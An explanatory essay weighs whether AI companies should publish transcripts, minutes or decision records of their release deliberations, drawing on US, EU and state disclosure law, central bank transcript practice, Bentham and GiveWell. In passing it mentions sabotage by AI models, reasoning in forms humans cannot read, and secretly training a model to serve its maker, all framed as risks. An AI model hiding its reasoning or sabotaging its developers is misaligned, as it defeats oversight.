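# Should AI organizations publish records of their internal strategic deliberations?

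## What could be published, and what AI companies publish now

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Their leaders decide in private whether to train a new model, release it, delay it or restrict who can use it. Outsiders see the result, usually with a document that describes how the company tested the model. They seldom see the deliberation, in which the people responsible weighed their options. Whether companies should publish records of these deliberations depends a good deal on the kind of record.

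### The records that a decision leaves

Suppose that a week before a company plans to release a new model, an ambiguous test result suggests the model could give an amateur real help with making a biological weapon. Some researchers think the test is badly designed, and others want to hold the model back until they rerun it. The company could release on schedule, add filters first, offer the model only to vetted customers, or wait.

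By the time somebody decides, the records of the argument include chat messages between the researchers, notes from two or three meetings, a write-up of the test, a recommendation from the safety committee to the chief executive, perhaps a memo from an employee who objects, and a few lines in the board's minutes.

Real procedures look much like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs several of them from the companies' own policies. At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and can do so without the group's recommendation, but the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible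 Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety policy, receive similar reports and make the final decision. They share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Each step produces a document that the company could publish, summarise or keep private.

Four kinds of record matter most. A transcript is a near-verbatim record of a meeting that shows who said what. Minutes are an edited summary of a meeting, with or without names. A decision record is a written account of one decision that covers the evidence, the options, the objections, who decided and why. A disagreement log lists the objections people raised before a decision, with the answer to each.

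In the example, a transcript would show a particular biologist calling the test result alarming and a product manager asking what a month's delay would cost. The minutes might reduce this to a sentence noting that the committee discussed the test's reliability. A decision record would state that the company considered waiting but released the model with extra filters, and that the chief executive made the choice. The disagreement log would contain the biologist's objection and the reply, so a reader could judge how good the reply was.

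### Four choices in any publication rule

A rule for publishing records of strategic deliberations has to specify how much the company writes down, whether the records include names, how long the company waits before releasing them, and who may read them.

A company first has to decide how much detail to record, because it can't later publish what it didn't record. If it keeps a full transcript, it can later publish either the transcript or minutes condensed from it.

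Attribution means naming the person who held each view in the published record. Names let outsiders see whose judgment was sound, but they also let future employers and angry customers see who held which view. Removing the names does not always make people anonymous. If a five-person committee has one biologist, readers can guess who raised the point about laboratory protocols.

The release lag is the time between a meeting and the publication of its record. The US Federal Reserve holds back the transcripts of its interest-rate meetings for about five years. A lag that long would suit AI poorly, because the newest transcripts available in December 2026 would date from December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

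A company can release a record to the public, to a regulator, or to an outside evaluator who has promised confidentiality. It can also publish a redacted version, with specified passages removed, and show the full text to fewer people. The choice of readers affects the other three choices, because a company that trusts its readers can more safely give them more detail, include names, and share the record sooner.

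### What companies disclose

The basic public document is the safety framework, a policy in which a company explains which catastrophic risks it tests for, what results would call for stronger protections, and who decides. Twelve companies have published one since the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. Companies revise these frameworks often. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the then-current versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all issued between April and September 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its version again.

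A framework describes how a company intends to decide. Companies publish their conclusions about a particular model in a system card, which accompanies the release and reports the tests, results and safeguards. Some companies also write risk reports, which assess the danger from their models more broadly. Anthropic has published one on sabotage by its own models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic shared existing internal documents with METR, an independent evaluation group, and answered its questions about the risks. The paper also collects details that companies have volunteered about their internal use of models, such as OpenAI's remark that its researchers used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug a training run. These details are useful, but they cover what a model does and omit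 what anyone at the company thought about allowing it.

OpenAI's written commitments go further. For major deployments, it commits to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluation results, "our reasoning for the deployment decision" and any other context about the model that was decisive. *Transparency in AI Lab Governance* (Nallagundla, 2025) compares this with Anthropic's policy of the same year and notes that OpenAI's stated purpose is public awareness, while Anthropic's is to enable "examination of our actions". Of the two companies, only OpenAI commits in its policy to give reasons for each major release. But the policy doesn't require OpenAI to disclose what its Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether some members wanted to delay the release, or whether leadership overruled the group.

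Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%.

The scores on openness varied more:

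| What the framework promises | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| To tell the public about risks and assessments | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, 75% each | Google DeepMind, 25% |
| To describe the company's governance of risk | Microsoft, 90%; OpenAI, Amazon, G42 and Naver, 75% each | Google DeepMind, xAI, Cohere and Magic, 10% each |
| To let outside evaluators report without interference | None | All twelve companies, 0% |

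These scores cover only written promises, and Stelling and colleagues warn that actual practice may be better or worse. Google DeepMind scored 25% because its framework lists the capabilities it tracks but doesn't commit the company to publishing system cards or any other account of its assessments. But Charnock and colleagues count Google DeepMind among the companies that routinely report benchmark results when they release a model.

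The governance row matters more here. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review safety decisions. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", so a reader of that version cannot tell which committee's minutes to ask for. Most of the companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to release or hold a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. But executives generally have the final say, and many of the commitments to pause use phrases such as "may consider".

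Companies sometimes explain a strategic decision at length. In 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework the commitment to pause development unilaterally, and it published extensive reasoning for the change. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind that weakened commitments without a clear justification. An explanation written after the decision differs from a record of the debate because it gives the arguments that prevailed and can leave out the people who found them unconvincing.

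Anthropic has also recommended, in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), that the law require large developers to publish a safety framework, system cards, and a risk report at least every six months. A member of the public should be able to follow most of the reasoning in a risk report and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to everything the company knows. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish a review, including a view on whether the redactions were appropriate. The proposal would make the reasoning behind a risk assessment more public, but it would not require a company to publish its internal debate about what to do about the risk.

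### What the law requires

California was the first US state to legislate. The governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Between the two bills, the governor asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It listed how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of their models afterwards, but not the deliberations of executives.

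The statute takes the same approach. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its heaviest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. (Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 and suggests that one based on capabilities may eventually make more sense, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.) These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they review their risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy". With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

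These disclosures describe a developer's general procedure and its conclusions. The developer need not disclose which options it considered for a given model, or who objected. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, but there is no similar duty to justify releasing a model.

The law also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security or public safety from the documents it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

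New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is close to a copy of California's law and adds no requirements about deliberation. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles much the same topics as in California. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and breaking one's own framework counts as a violation. That last provision gives companies some reason to keep their promises, though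 it may also tempt them to promise little.

The European Union comes closer with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), released on July 10. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must send a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before putting the model on the market. In the report, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether people outside the company influenced the decision.

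This covers most of what a decision record would contain, but companies have no express duty to report objections or the options they rejected. They also write the account themselves, so the AI Office gets a description of the deliberation but no direct evidence of it. The public gets much less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies keep detailed records for at least ten years but publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is needed to reduce risks.

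So none of the three regimes lets the public see the deliberation behind a release, and the American rules may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that US senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to stop the release of unsafe models.

### Four positions

People hold four main positions on whether companies should go beyond these rules. Some want companies to publish transcripts or full minutes of their discussions, because only the discussion shows how seriously leaders took a warning. Others want companies to publish each decision with its reasons and dissents, but keep the discussion private so that people can think aloud. A third group wants outside evaluators to see the whole record and report their conclusions to the public, since much of the detail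 is too sensitive to publish. A fourth group wants deliberation to stay private, because people who expect an audience stop saying what they think.

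## How central banks publish their deliberations

AI companies don't routinely publish transcripts of their release decisions, so the industry offers little evidence about which of these groups is right. There is more evidence from central banks, including the US Federal Reserve, which has released transcripts of its interest-rate meetings since 1994. Researchers have studied these transcripts closely.

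The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, consists of the seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors and five representatives of the regional Reserve Banks (Federal Reserve, 2025). Like the leaders of an AI company weighing a release, they are a small group of specialists who have to make decisions with incomplete data, and a mistake mostly harms people outside the room. Outsiders also act on what the committee says. Todd (2016) reports in *A Corollary of Accountability* that Wayne Angell, a governor who left the Board in 1994, promptly began charging clients $100 a minute for his insight into Fed policy. Todd's history is an insider's account, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, but it draws heavily on transcripts of the calls and meetings in which officials argued about disclosure.

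### How the Fed came to release its transcripts

The FOMC kept detailed minutes from 1936, with names attached to views, and treated them as confidential. In 1964 a congressman, Wright Patman, demanded recent ones. The Fed's chair refused, but sent all the minutes from before 1961 to the National Archives, and a lag of about five years became normal. After the Freedom of Information Act took effect in 1967, the committee moved the detailed account into a separate document, the Memorandum of Discussion, which could run to 100 pages or more. A law student sued for faster access in 1975 and won in the lower courts. The chair at the time, Arthur Burns, feared that the memorandum would attract lawsuits for as long as it existed, and in 1976 the committee stopped producing it. (The Fed eventually won the case, in 1981.)

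Burns also told staff to start keeping the rough transcripts they typed from tapes of each meeting, in case the Fed ever had to reconstruct the missing memoranda. They continued to record over the tapes. Some governors seem to have known about the transcripts for years, but other members believed no verbatim record survived. By 1993 the Fed had 17 years of transcripts in four locked file drawers near the chair's office. Stephen Axilrod, the Fed's top monetary policy official until 1986, later said he had tried to get permission to destroy them, but nobody would give it after the scandal over President Nixon's tapes.

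Representative Henry González of Texas, who became chair of the House Banking Committee in 1989, wanted the Fed to publish minutes within a week and videotapes of its meetings within about two months. The Fed waited about six weeks to announce its decisions, but some leaked sooner. Between March 1989 and May 1993, *The Wall Street Journal* reported a third of them within a week of the meeting. In the autumn of 1993, González called the whole FOMC to testify and asked its members to describe any notes or records they knew of.

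On a conference call on October 15, the chair, Alan Greenspan, told his colleagues that the Fed held "raw, unedited transcripts" going back more than ten years. Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank, who had attended meetings in the mid-1970s, said he had understood that there were none. Four days later Greenspan told González's committee that staff prepared an unedited transcript and kept it locked up. The *Journal* gave the disclosure one sentence near the end of its report. The transcripts became front-page news a week later, when González accused the Fed of "a code of silence".

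The FOMC looked into replacing the transcripts with summaries and destroying the originals, but the Federal Records Act covered them and the National Archives had strong reservations. The Justice Department had also just told agencies to favour disclosure by default, and González could subpoena the documents anyway. On November 16 the committee agreed to release the old transcripts after five years. Greenspan had opposed opening up the discussions at all because he expected bland, written presentations to replace debate. Governor Lawrence Lindsey preferred never to release the transcripts or, failing that, to delay their release for as close to 30 years as possible.

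Several members of the Federal Open Market Committee thought a three-year delay would be enough. The committee settled on five years mainly because Greenspan and others guessed that was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend. The Fed now justifies the delay differently, saying in *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* that it helps participants have "a candid and free exchange of views". That may well be true, but the committee had no evidence that five years would protect candour better than three, and an AI company has no particular reason to copy the number.

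The first batch of transcripts, about 350 pages from the second half of 1988, came out in March 1994. Early in 1995 the FOMC made the arrangement permanent and applied it to future meetings. The lag is often longer than five years because the Fed releases a whole calendar year at once. It published all of the 2010 transcripts in January 2016, when the earliest were about six years old. Todd concludes that trying to keep the transcripts secret caused the Fed far more trouble than their contents did.

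### What the Fed and other central banks publish

The Federal Reserve publishes three main accounts of each meeting. The statement comes out immediately afterwards and gives the decision and its rationale, each member's vote, and a brief explanation of any dissent (Federal Reserve, *Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meetings are not open to the public*, 2020). The minutes follow three weeks after the decision. They list attendees, record votes by name, and summarise the arguments, generally without saying who made them.

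According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, staff produce the transcript from an audio recording soon after the meeting and edit it lightly for readability. Participants then have several weeks to check it for accuracy. Before publication, the Fed removes a very small amount of confidential information about foreign officials, businesses and identifiable people, leaving visible gaps. It also releases the staff's briefing papers after about five years, so readers can compare what members said with the briefings they had received.

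The Fed has also tried releasing names later than content. Each participant submits an economic forecast four times a year, and after five years the Fed publishes the individual forecasts with random numbers in place of names. For forecasts from 2007 to 2015, it waits ten years to release the key that links numbers to names. It cut that delay to five years for forecasts from March 2016 onward. An AI company could likewise publish written recommendations about a release first and name who wrote them later.

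Other central banks have made different choices:

| Central bank | Record | Attribution | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Minutes | Votes by name, views mostly without | Three weeks |
| US Federal Reserve | Transcript | Every speaker | About five years |
| Bank of England | Minutes | Votes by name | None: published with the decision |
| Bank of England | Transcript of the deciding session only | Every speaker | Eight years |
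| Bank of Japan | Transcript | Every speaker | Ten years |
| European Central Bank | Summary account | Members' views without names | About four weeks |
| Sweden's Riksbank | Minutes | Votes and views by name | Within two weeks |

The European Central Bank (ECB) also keeps confidential minutes, but sources disagree about when it will release them. The Federal Reserve lists a 20-year lag for the ECB, with the first release in 2028. *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (Warsh, 2014) lists a 30-year lag, which fits the 2028 date better because the ECB was established in 1998.

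Sweden's Riksbank publishes minutes within weeks that show which member held which view, whereas the Fed's transcripts reveal this only after years. On the index of central bank transparency that Warsh used, only the central banks of Sweden and New Zealand scored above the Bank of England in 2014, and neither published transcripts. The index gives no credit for transcripts, so it can't show whether they are worth publishing. But a central bank can evidently be open about its reasons and disagreements without them.

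### The Warsh review

Britain had a similar episode to the González affair in March 2014, when the Bank of England confirmed at a parliamentary hearing that it recorded the meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee and deleted the recordings after publishing the minutes. According to an LSE blog post, Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the hearing, asked why the Bank didn't publish transcripts as the Fed did. The following month, the Bank announced in *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings* (2014) that Kevin Warsh, who had sat on the FOMC from 2006 to 2011, would review the question. He listened to recordings of the British committee and interviewed everyone who had served on it since 2007.

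Warsh argued that transparency should serve four purposes, each with its own timescale. The public needs an explanation of a decision immediately. Holding members to account takes longer, because it takes time to see whether they were right, and historians can wait longer still. The fourth purpose is making good decisions, which depends on the quality of the discussion. Warsh thought badly designed transparency could damage that discussion, and he believed publication had contributed to less robust debate and more prepared speeches at the Fed.

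The British committee met over two days, and Warsh heard two very different kinds of conversation on the recordings. On the Wednesday afternoon, its nine members tried out explanations for puzzling data, criticised each other's ideas and dropped the weaker ones. On the Thursday morning, each member in turn explained how they would vote and why. In terms Warsh borrowed from the management scholars David Garvin and Michael Roberto, Wednesday was mostly inquiry, in which people test several options together, and Thursday was mostly advocacy, in which they argue for one.

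Warsh therefore recommended that the Bank neither record nor transcribe the first day, and that it publish a transcript of the second after five to ten years, together with the main staff briefings. To make up for the missing record, he wanted the minutes to describe more of the first day's argument, including the rival hypotheses and how much weight members gave them. He also proposed that the Bank promptly publish the decision with each member's vote, and that it hold eight meetings a year instead of twelve.

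The Bank of England chose to publish transcripts after eight years. It releases minutes faster than Warsh proposed, and now publishes them in full at noon with the decision, according to its *Monetary policy* page. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Committee dates for 2024* (2023) announced that the first transcripts, covering meetings from March to December 2015, were due on January 11, 2024. The release scheduled for January 2026 covered 2017.

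Warsh's division has an obvious appeal for an AI company. A safety committee could argue off the record about whether a test result means anything, then hold a recorded session in which each member recommends releasing the model or waiting, and gives reasons. Members could raise half-formed worries in the first discussion without being quoted years later, but their recommendations would still be recorded under their names.

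The transcript leaves out the part of the meeting in which people are most likely to change their minds. If a researcher raised an alarm on the first day and colleagues talked her out of it, the transcript would show only that she agreed with everyone else. Readers could learn about the alarm only from the minutes, which the committee approves. Warsh warned that televising meetings would drive the real debate into informal gatherings beforehand. His own scheme also allows an unrecorded discussion before the recorded one, but makes it official and uses the minutes as a partial check.

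### What Warsh has changed at the Fed

Warsh became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026 and soon began cutting its communications. The statement after his first meeting, in June, was 132 words long, down from 341 in April (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). It left out forward guidance, or hints about the Fed's next moves. Warsh thinks markets depend too heavily on these hints. In November, *美联储重磅改革落地* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reported that the question period at the chair's press conferences had also shrunk, from about 45 minutes to about 30.

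Warsh is also reducing the number of votes on rates. On November 12 the Fed revised its calendar for 2027. It will still hold eight meetings, but the one on October 26–27 will cover only long-term strategy, with no rate vote and no statement afterwards. From 2028 the committee will vote on rates six times a year, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*. Warsh's explanation recalls his advice to the Bank of England. He wants a group of people who think differently to have time for large questions, and he thinks the calendar shapes the quality of their discussion.

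Fed officials mostly seem to support the new calendar, but several former officials dislike combining it with a quieter chair. William English, a former director of the Fed's monetary affairs division, told the *Times* that communication matters more when meetings are further apart. Donald Kohn, the FOMC's secretary during the González affair and later the Fed's vice chair, argued that clearer signals could help the Fed avoid abrupt moves. But Warsh doesn't control everything the public hears. *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Fed officials other than the chair have been speaking more and more often over the last few decades.

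So far Warsh has cut what the Fed tells markets about its future decisions, but none of these changes altered the release of minutes or transcripts. At the end of July 2026, after the June cuts, the Fed still listed a lag of three weeks for minutes and about five years for transcripts. The November announcement concerned the calendar.

The strategy meeting in October 2027 may test that. The Fed's policy is to publish minutes of "each regularly scheduled meeting", which on a plain reading includes this one. But a long discussion without a vote looks a lot like the first day of a Bank of England policy meeting, which Warsh thought the Bank shouldn't even record.

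### Limits of the comparison

Central banks are public bodies, and the law strongly influenced what they disclosed. The Fed released its transcripts because it couldn't lawfully destroy them, expected that freedom of information requests would force it to release the older ones, and faced a congressman who could subpoena them. Greenspan considered ending the recordings in 1993 but decided it was the wrong time. A private AI company that didn't want to publish could stop recording with less to fear than the Fed had, unless a law required it to keep records.

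Central banks are also accountable for meeting an official mandate. When the FOMC adopted its release policy in 1995, the Fed's vice chair, Alan Blinder, justified it by saying that independence carries "a corollary of accountability". Elected governments had given the Fed its powers and could ask how it used them. In Britain, the government even sets the 2% inflation target, so readers of the transcripts know what the speakers were supposed to achieve. No legislature has given AI companies a comparable goal, so readers of their deliberations would disagree about what counted as success.

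The Fed has no competitors, so it loses nothing if central bankers in Tokyo or Frankfurt learn how it reasons, and it needs to remove very little from its transcripts before publishing them. An AI company's discussion about releasing a model might cover training methods, costs, customers, weaknesses in the safeguards and a rival's expected launch date. The company would have to remove much more, and readers would have to trust that it had removed the right things.

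FOMC members decide several times a year whether to raise interest rates, lower them or leave them alone. Over time, a reader can compare what each member predicted with what the economy did, and the committee can correct a mistake at its next meeting. An AI company might instead decide whether to release a model one month and whether to drop a safety commitment the next. It also can't recall a model after letting the public download it. Where executives have the final say, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, there may be no vote to record.

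Warsh thought his scheme suited only some committees. He advised against extending it to the Bank of England's board for supervising individual banks, because that board works with confidential data about particular firms and decides by consensus. He also advised waiting three to five years before reconsidering it for the committee that guards against financial crises. That committee handles similar data and focuses mainly on unlikely disasters. Transparency also varies within the Fed. The newsletter Notes on the Crises (2024) complains of a "shockingly uneven degree of transparency" between the FOMC and the Board of Governors, which supervises banks.

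Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release is more like the work of these other bodies than like setting interest rates. The decision involves confidential details about a product, and the danger may be unlikely but severe. If a company delays a model and no disaster follows, even a complete transcript may not show whether the delay was necessary.

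## The case for publishing the discussion itself

Supporters of publishing transcripts or recordings mainly want to see how people reached a decision, which a transcript can show even when nobody can tell whether the decision was right. They usually accept a delay before publication. Their case combines an old argument about governments with a complaint about companies that write the only account of their own decisions.

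### From public risk to public transcripts

When a company releases a model that might help an amateur make a weapon, people who never used the product bear part of the risk. Supporters think the company owes those people a justification. Political theorists usually make this argument about governments. Hayward argues in *Why does publicity matter?* that publicity constrains powerful people to deal politically with those their actions affect. A company that can expose a whole country to danger arguably has that kind of power.

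Carmakers also impose risks on strangers, but they aren't expected to publish the minutes of their design meetings, because a regulator can crash a car into a wall and measure the damage. With a new AI model, the company holds most of the evidence, and experts still disagree about what would count as safe. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about California's vetoed AI safety bill, both argued that the public can't deliberate about AI policy without knowing what companies are building. They proposed milder measures than publishing transcripts, including prompt notice of major new capabilities and redacted versions of each company's argument that its models are safe.

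Outsiders can't rely on a company's written justification alone, because the company chooses what to leave out. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complains in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". According to the article, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1.

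A company can also publish an account that is accurate and still misleading. Suppose the committee with the ambiguous biology test is leaning towards waiting until somebody mentions that a competitor will launch next week, and opinion shifts. The decision record might explain that new filters had reduced the risk enough, which everyone in the room may sincerely believe, without mentioning the competitor. A transcript would show which risks people knew about, who objected, and what changed their minds, at least if they said it in the meeting.

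Supporters also expect people to prepare more carefully and give better reasons when they know others will read what they said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of this argument from the political theorist Jon Elster, who wrote of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". An executive who wants to beat a rival to market can't easily say so in front of an audience, and has to argue that the release serves the public. After making that argument, the executive may find it awkward to refuse the extra filters that would make it true.

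This last prediction about behaviour could be wrong, because an audience may also make people conform. If so, transcripts would still reveal more than summaries do, but the discussions themselves would be worse.

### Bentham on publicity

The classic argument for publicity comes from a chapter of *An Essay on Political Tactics* (1791) by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, collected in *Works of Jeremy Bentham*. Bentham wrote the essay to advise France's new national assembly on how to run its proceedings, with the British Parliament as his main example. He assumed that power tempts the people who hold it, and that they behave better when the public can watch and judge them. He called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and concluded that a regular government shouldn't run on it (quoted on the quotation site WIST).

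Bentham's list of what an assembly should publish included every motion, the speeches for and against it, the votes with the voters' names, and the reports the assembly had relied on. The Fed now releases a similar record after about five years, but Bentham wanted the public to have it while they could still respond. He allowed exceptions where publicity would help an enemy, needlessly injure innocent people, or punish guilty ones too severely. An AI company could fit much of its deliberation under the first exception.

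He also answered people who thought the public too ignorant to judge. He argued that the public will judge anyway, and that keeping it uninformed only makes its judgments worse. His opponents were in effect withholding the evidence and then using the resulting ignorance to justify withholding it. In a similar dispute over AI, companies can fairly say that outsiders misunderstand their tests, and outsiders can reply that they have never seen the full results.

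Bruno (2017), in *Vigilance and Confidence*, reads Bentham as recommending a steady distrust of public authorities in general, but trust in particular officials who prove they deserve it. This gives a careful company a selfish reason to publish its deliberations. If every company keeps them private, outsiders can't easily tell a company whose leaders agonised over a warning from one whose leaders spent two minutes on it.

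The argument is somewhat weaker for a company than for a parliament. Voters who dislike what they read can remove a legislator but not a chief executive. They can stop buying the company's product, or press legislators to act, which takes longer and may not work.

### Total research transparency

The most far-reaching proposal for AI is "total research transparency", from July 2026. It is part of a larger plan for the United States and China to limit the pace of AI development and check each other's compliance. Companies would publish nearly all their frontier research, including algorithms, code, documentation, experiments and training runs. They would withhold the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a significant part of the training data, and a small amount of other sensitive information.

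Companies would do this research in special data centres, with monitors from both governments. A sealed database that no human could read would hold the weights and other secret material. A separate database would hold everything else, including the prompts people give to AI systems and the reasoning those systems write out as they work. Anyone could request material from this open database, or have an AI search it and write a report. Anything that left the data centres would also go into a free public archive.

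The plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte a second, because a thief might hide pieces of a model's weights in the outgoing files. It auctions this capacity, which comes to about 86 gigabytes a day and is plenty for text. The plan predicts that almost all algorithms will become public immediately. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the same data centres and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

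The main reason for openness is to improve decisions by governments and companies. If officials had to decide today whether a training method was too dangerous, they could get current information only from experts at the companies they were trying to regulate. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes in a developer's safety argument, and officials and courts could use the findings.

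Companies would decide differently because secrecy would no longer give them an advantage. Many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning in ordinary language. But each company has an incentive to explore designs that reason in a form humans can't read, in case a rival does so first and gets ahead. Under the plan, everyone would see any such attempt, and the company behind it would have to share the benefit at once. The plan is also meant to make it harder to abuse power, for example by secretly training a model to serve its maker's interests.

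The proposal covers research but not strategy meetings. Readers could learn that a company kept training a model after a worrying result, but not what its executives said about it. The logs might reveal some deliberation indirectly, since they would include what researchers asked their AI systems. The case for outside criticism also applies to meetings, but the argument about racing mostly doesn't, because a company could publish every board transcript and still keep its best algorithms secret.

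The plan acknowledges substantial drawbacks. Its guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary and only filtered reports came out, and 14% if the researchers couldn't leave either. It describes these numbers as very rough and says its writers aren't security experts. It also raises the concern that companies would avoid safety research that might embarrass them, because they could no longer hide the results. Similarly, a leader might decide not to ask a question in a meeting if the answer would look bad in print.

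### GiveWell's board meetings

GiveWell, a small nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, has come closer to publishing the discussion itself. For more than a decade after its founding in 2007, it released audio of its board meetings along with the written materials. Some of the discussions covered strategy, including whether to court major funders instead of concentrating on people who gave $250,000 a year or less. Coefficient Giving, a large funder that began as a project within GiveWell, still hosts a post announcing the audio of that meeting.

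GiveWell edited the recordings before releasing them. It removed three passages, a little over nine minutes in all, from the recording of its August 2020 meeting. It made cuts because of confidentiality agreements, legal matters, information about individual staff or candidates, and remarks that were both trivial and easy to misread. GiveWell's public list of mistakes includes two private references that it left in a recording in 2009.

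A few outsiders did listen. One transcribed a meeting as *June 2016 GiveWell board meeting*, which often identifies the speaker only as a male or female board member because the transcriber could recognise only GiveWell's two founders. Another listened to two meetings about raising executive pay, heard only two arguments for it, and found neither persuasive. In a forum thread, *Why did three GiveWell board members resign in April 2019?* (2019), someone looked for that month's audio and found that GiveWell hadn't posted it. GiveWell later released the recording, with eleven cuts totalling almost 28 minutes.

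GiveWell's board spent nearly all of its November 2019 meeting on individual employees, job candidates and a survey of staff morale. GiveWell withheld the entire recording, partly because a redacted version would have been short and hard to follow. The most common preference among staff was to keep the survey results private, because they expected less accurate answers if people knew the results would be public. This is slight evidence against the idea that an audience improves what people say, although a morale survey is not much like an argument about strategy.

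GiveWell then dropped audio altogether. Its *Update on Board meeting transparency* (2021) explains that the recordings did little to help people understand its work and took time to redact. GiveWell also suspected that recording had "imposed minor costs on the quality of the discussions". It replaced the audio with fuller briefing papers and began publishing the board's written questions with the staff's answers. A supporter of transcripts could object that GiveWell was judging how useful its own recordings were to other people. Still, few organisations have been as willing to publish, and GiveWell decided that written records explained its work better.

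Those records can reveal things few companies would volunteer, such as a major backer's plan to give less. In GiveWell's *Responses to Board comments* from August 2023, staff told the board that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to keep reducing its support from the $350 million it gave in 2022.

But GiveWell withholds a lot. Its *Our Approach to Transparency* allows it to keep anything sensitive private when it sees major downsides to sharing and little benefit. For the October 2025 meeting, GiveWell (2026) listed 19 documents besides the minutes. It published five in full and nine with redactions, and withheld the other five. GiveWell has also withheld material about strategy. GiveWell (2025) did not publish the "GiveWell 2030 Strategy" that its board received in March 2025. In August, GiveWell (2025) redacted a later version of its vision for 2030 and withheld a summary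 of the risks it faced.

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has been a director of GiveWell, which publishes the minutes of its board meetings. *Minutes for the August 28, 2024 Meeting of The Clear Fund* list her among the directors present.

GiveWell's experience only partly applies to an AI company. GiveWell asks the public to follow its recommendations, so openness is part of what it offers, and it loses little if another charity evaluator copies its reasoning. In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016), who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, wrote that nearly complete openness suited GiveWell but not a funder working on contested issues, where opponents could read its plans and anticipate its next move. Explaining complicated judgments also took a long time. He spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of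 advanced AI, and they still only outlined his reasons. An AI company also has opponents, and its rivals would read a transcript more closely than anyone else.

### Whether a delay is enough

No major AI company publishes recordings or transcripts of its strategy meetings. This shows at least that the companies see no advantage in doing so, and critics can take it as a sign that the idea is unworkable. But the Federal Reserve also saw no advantage in releasing transcripts of its meetings before Congress pressed it to do so.

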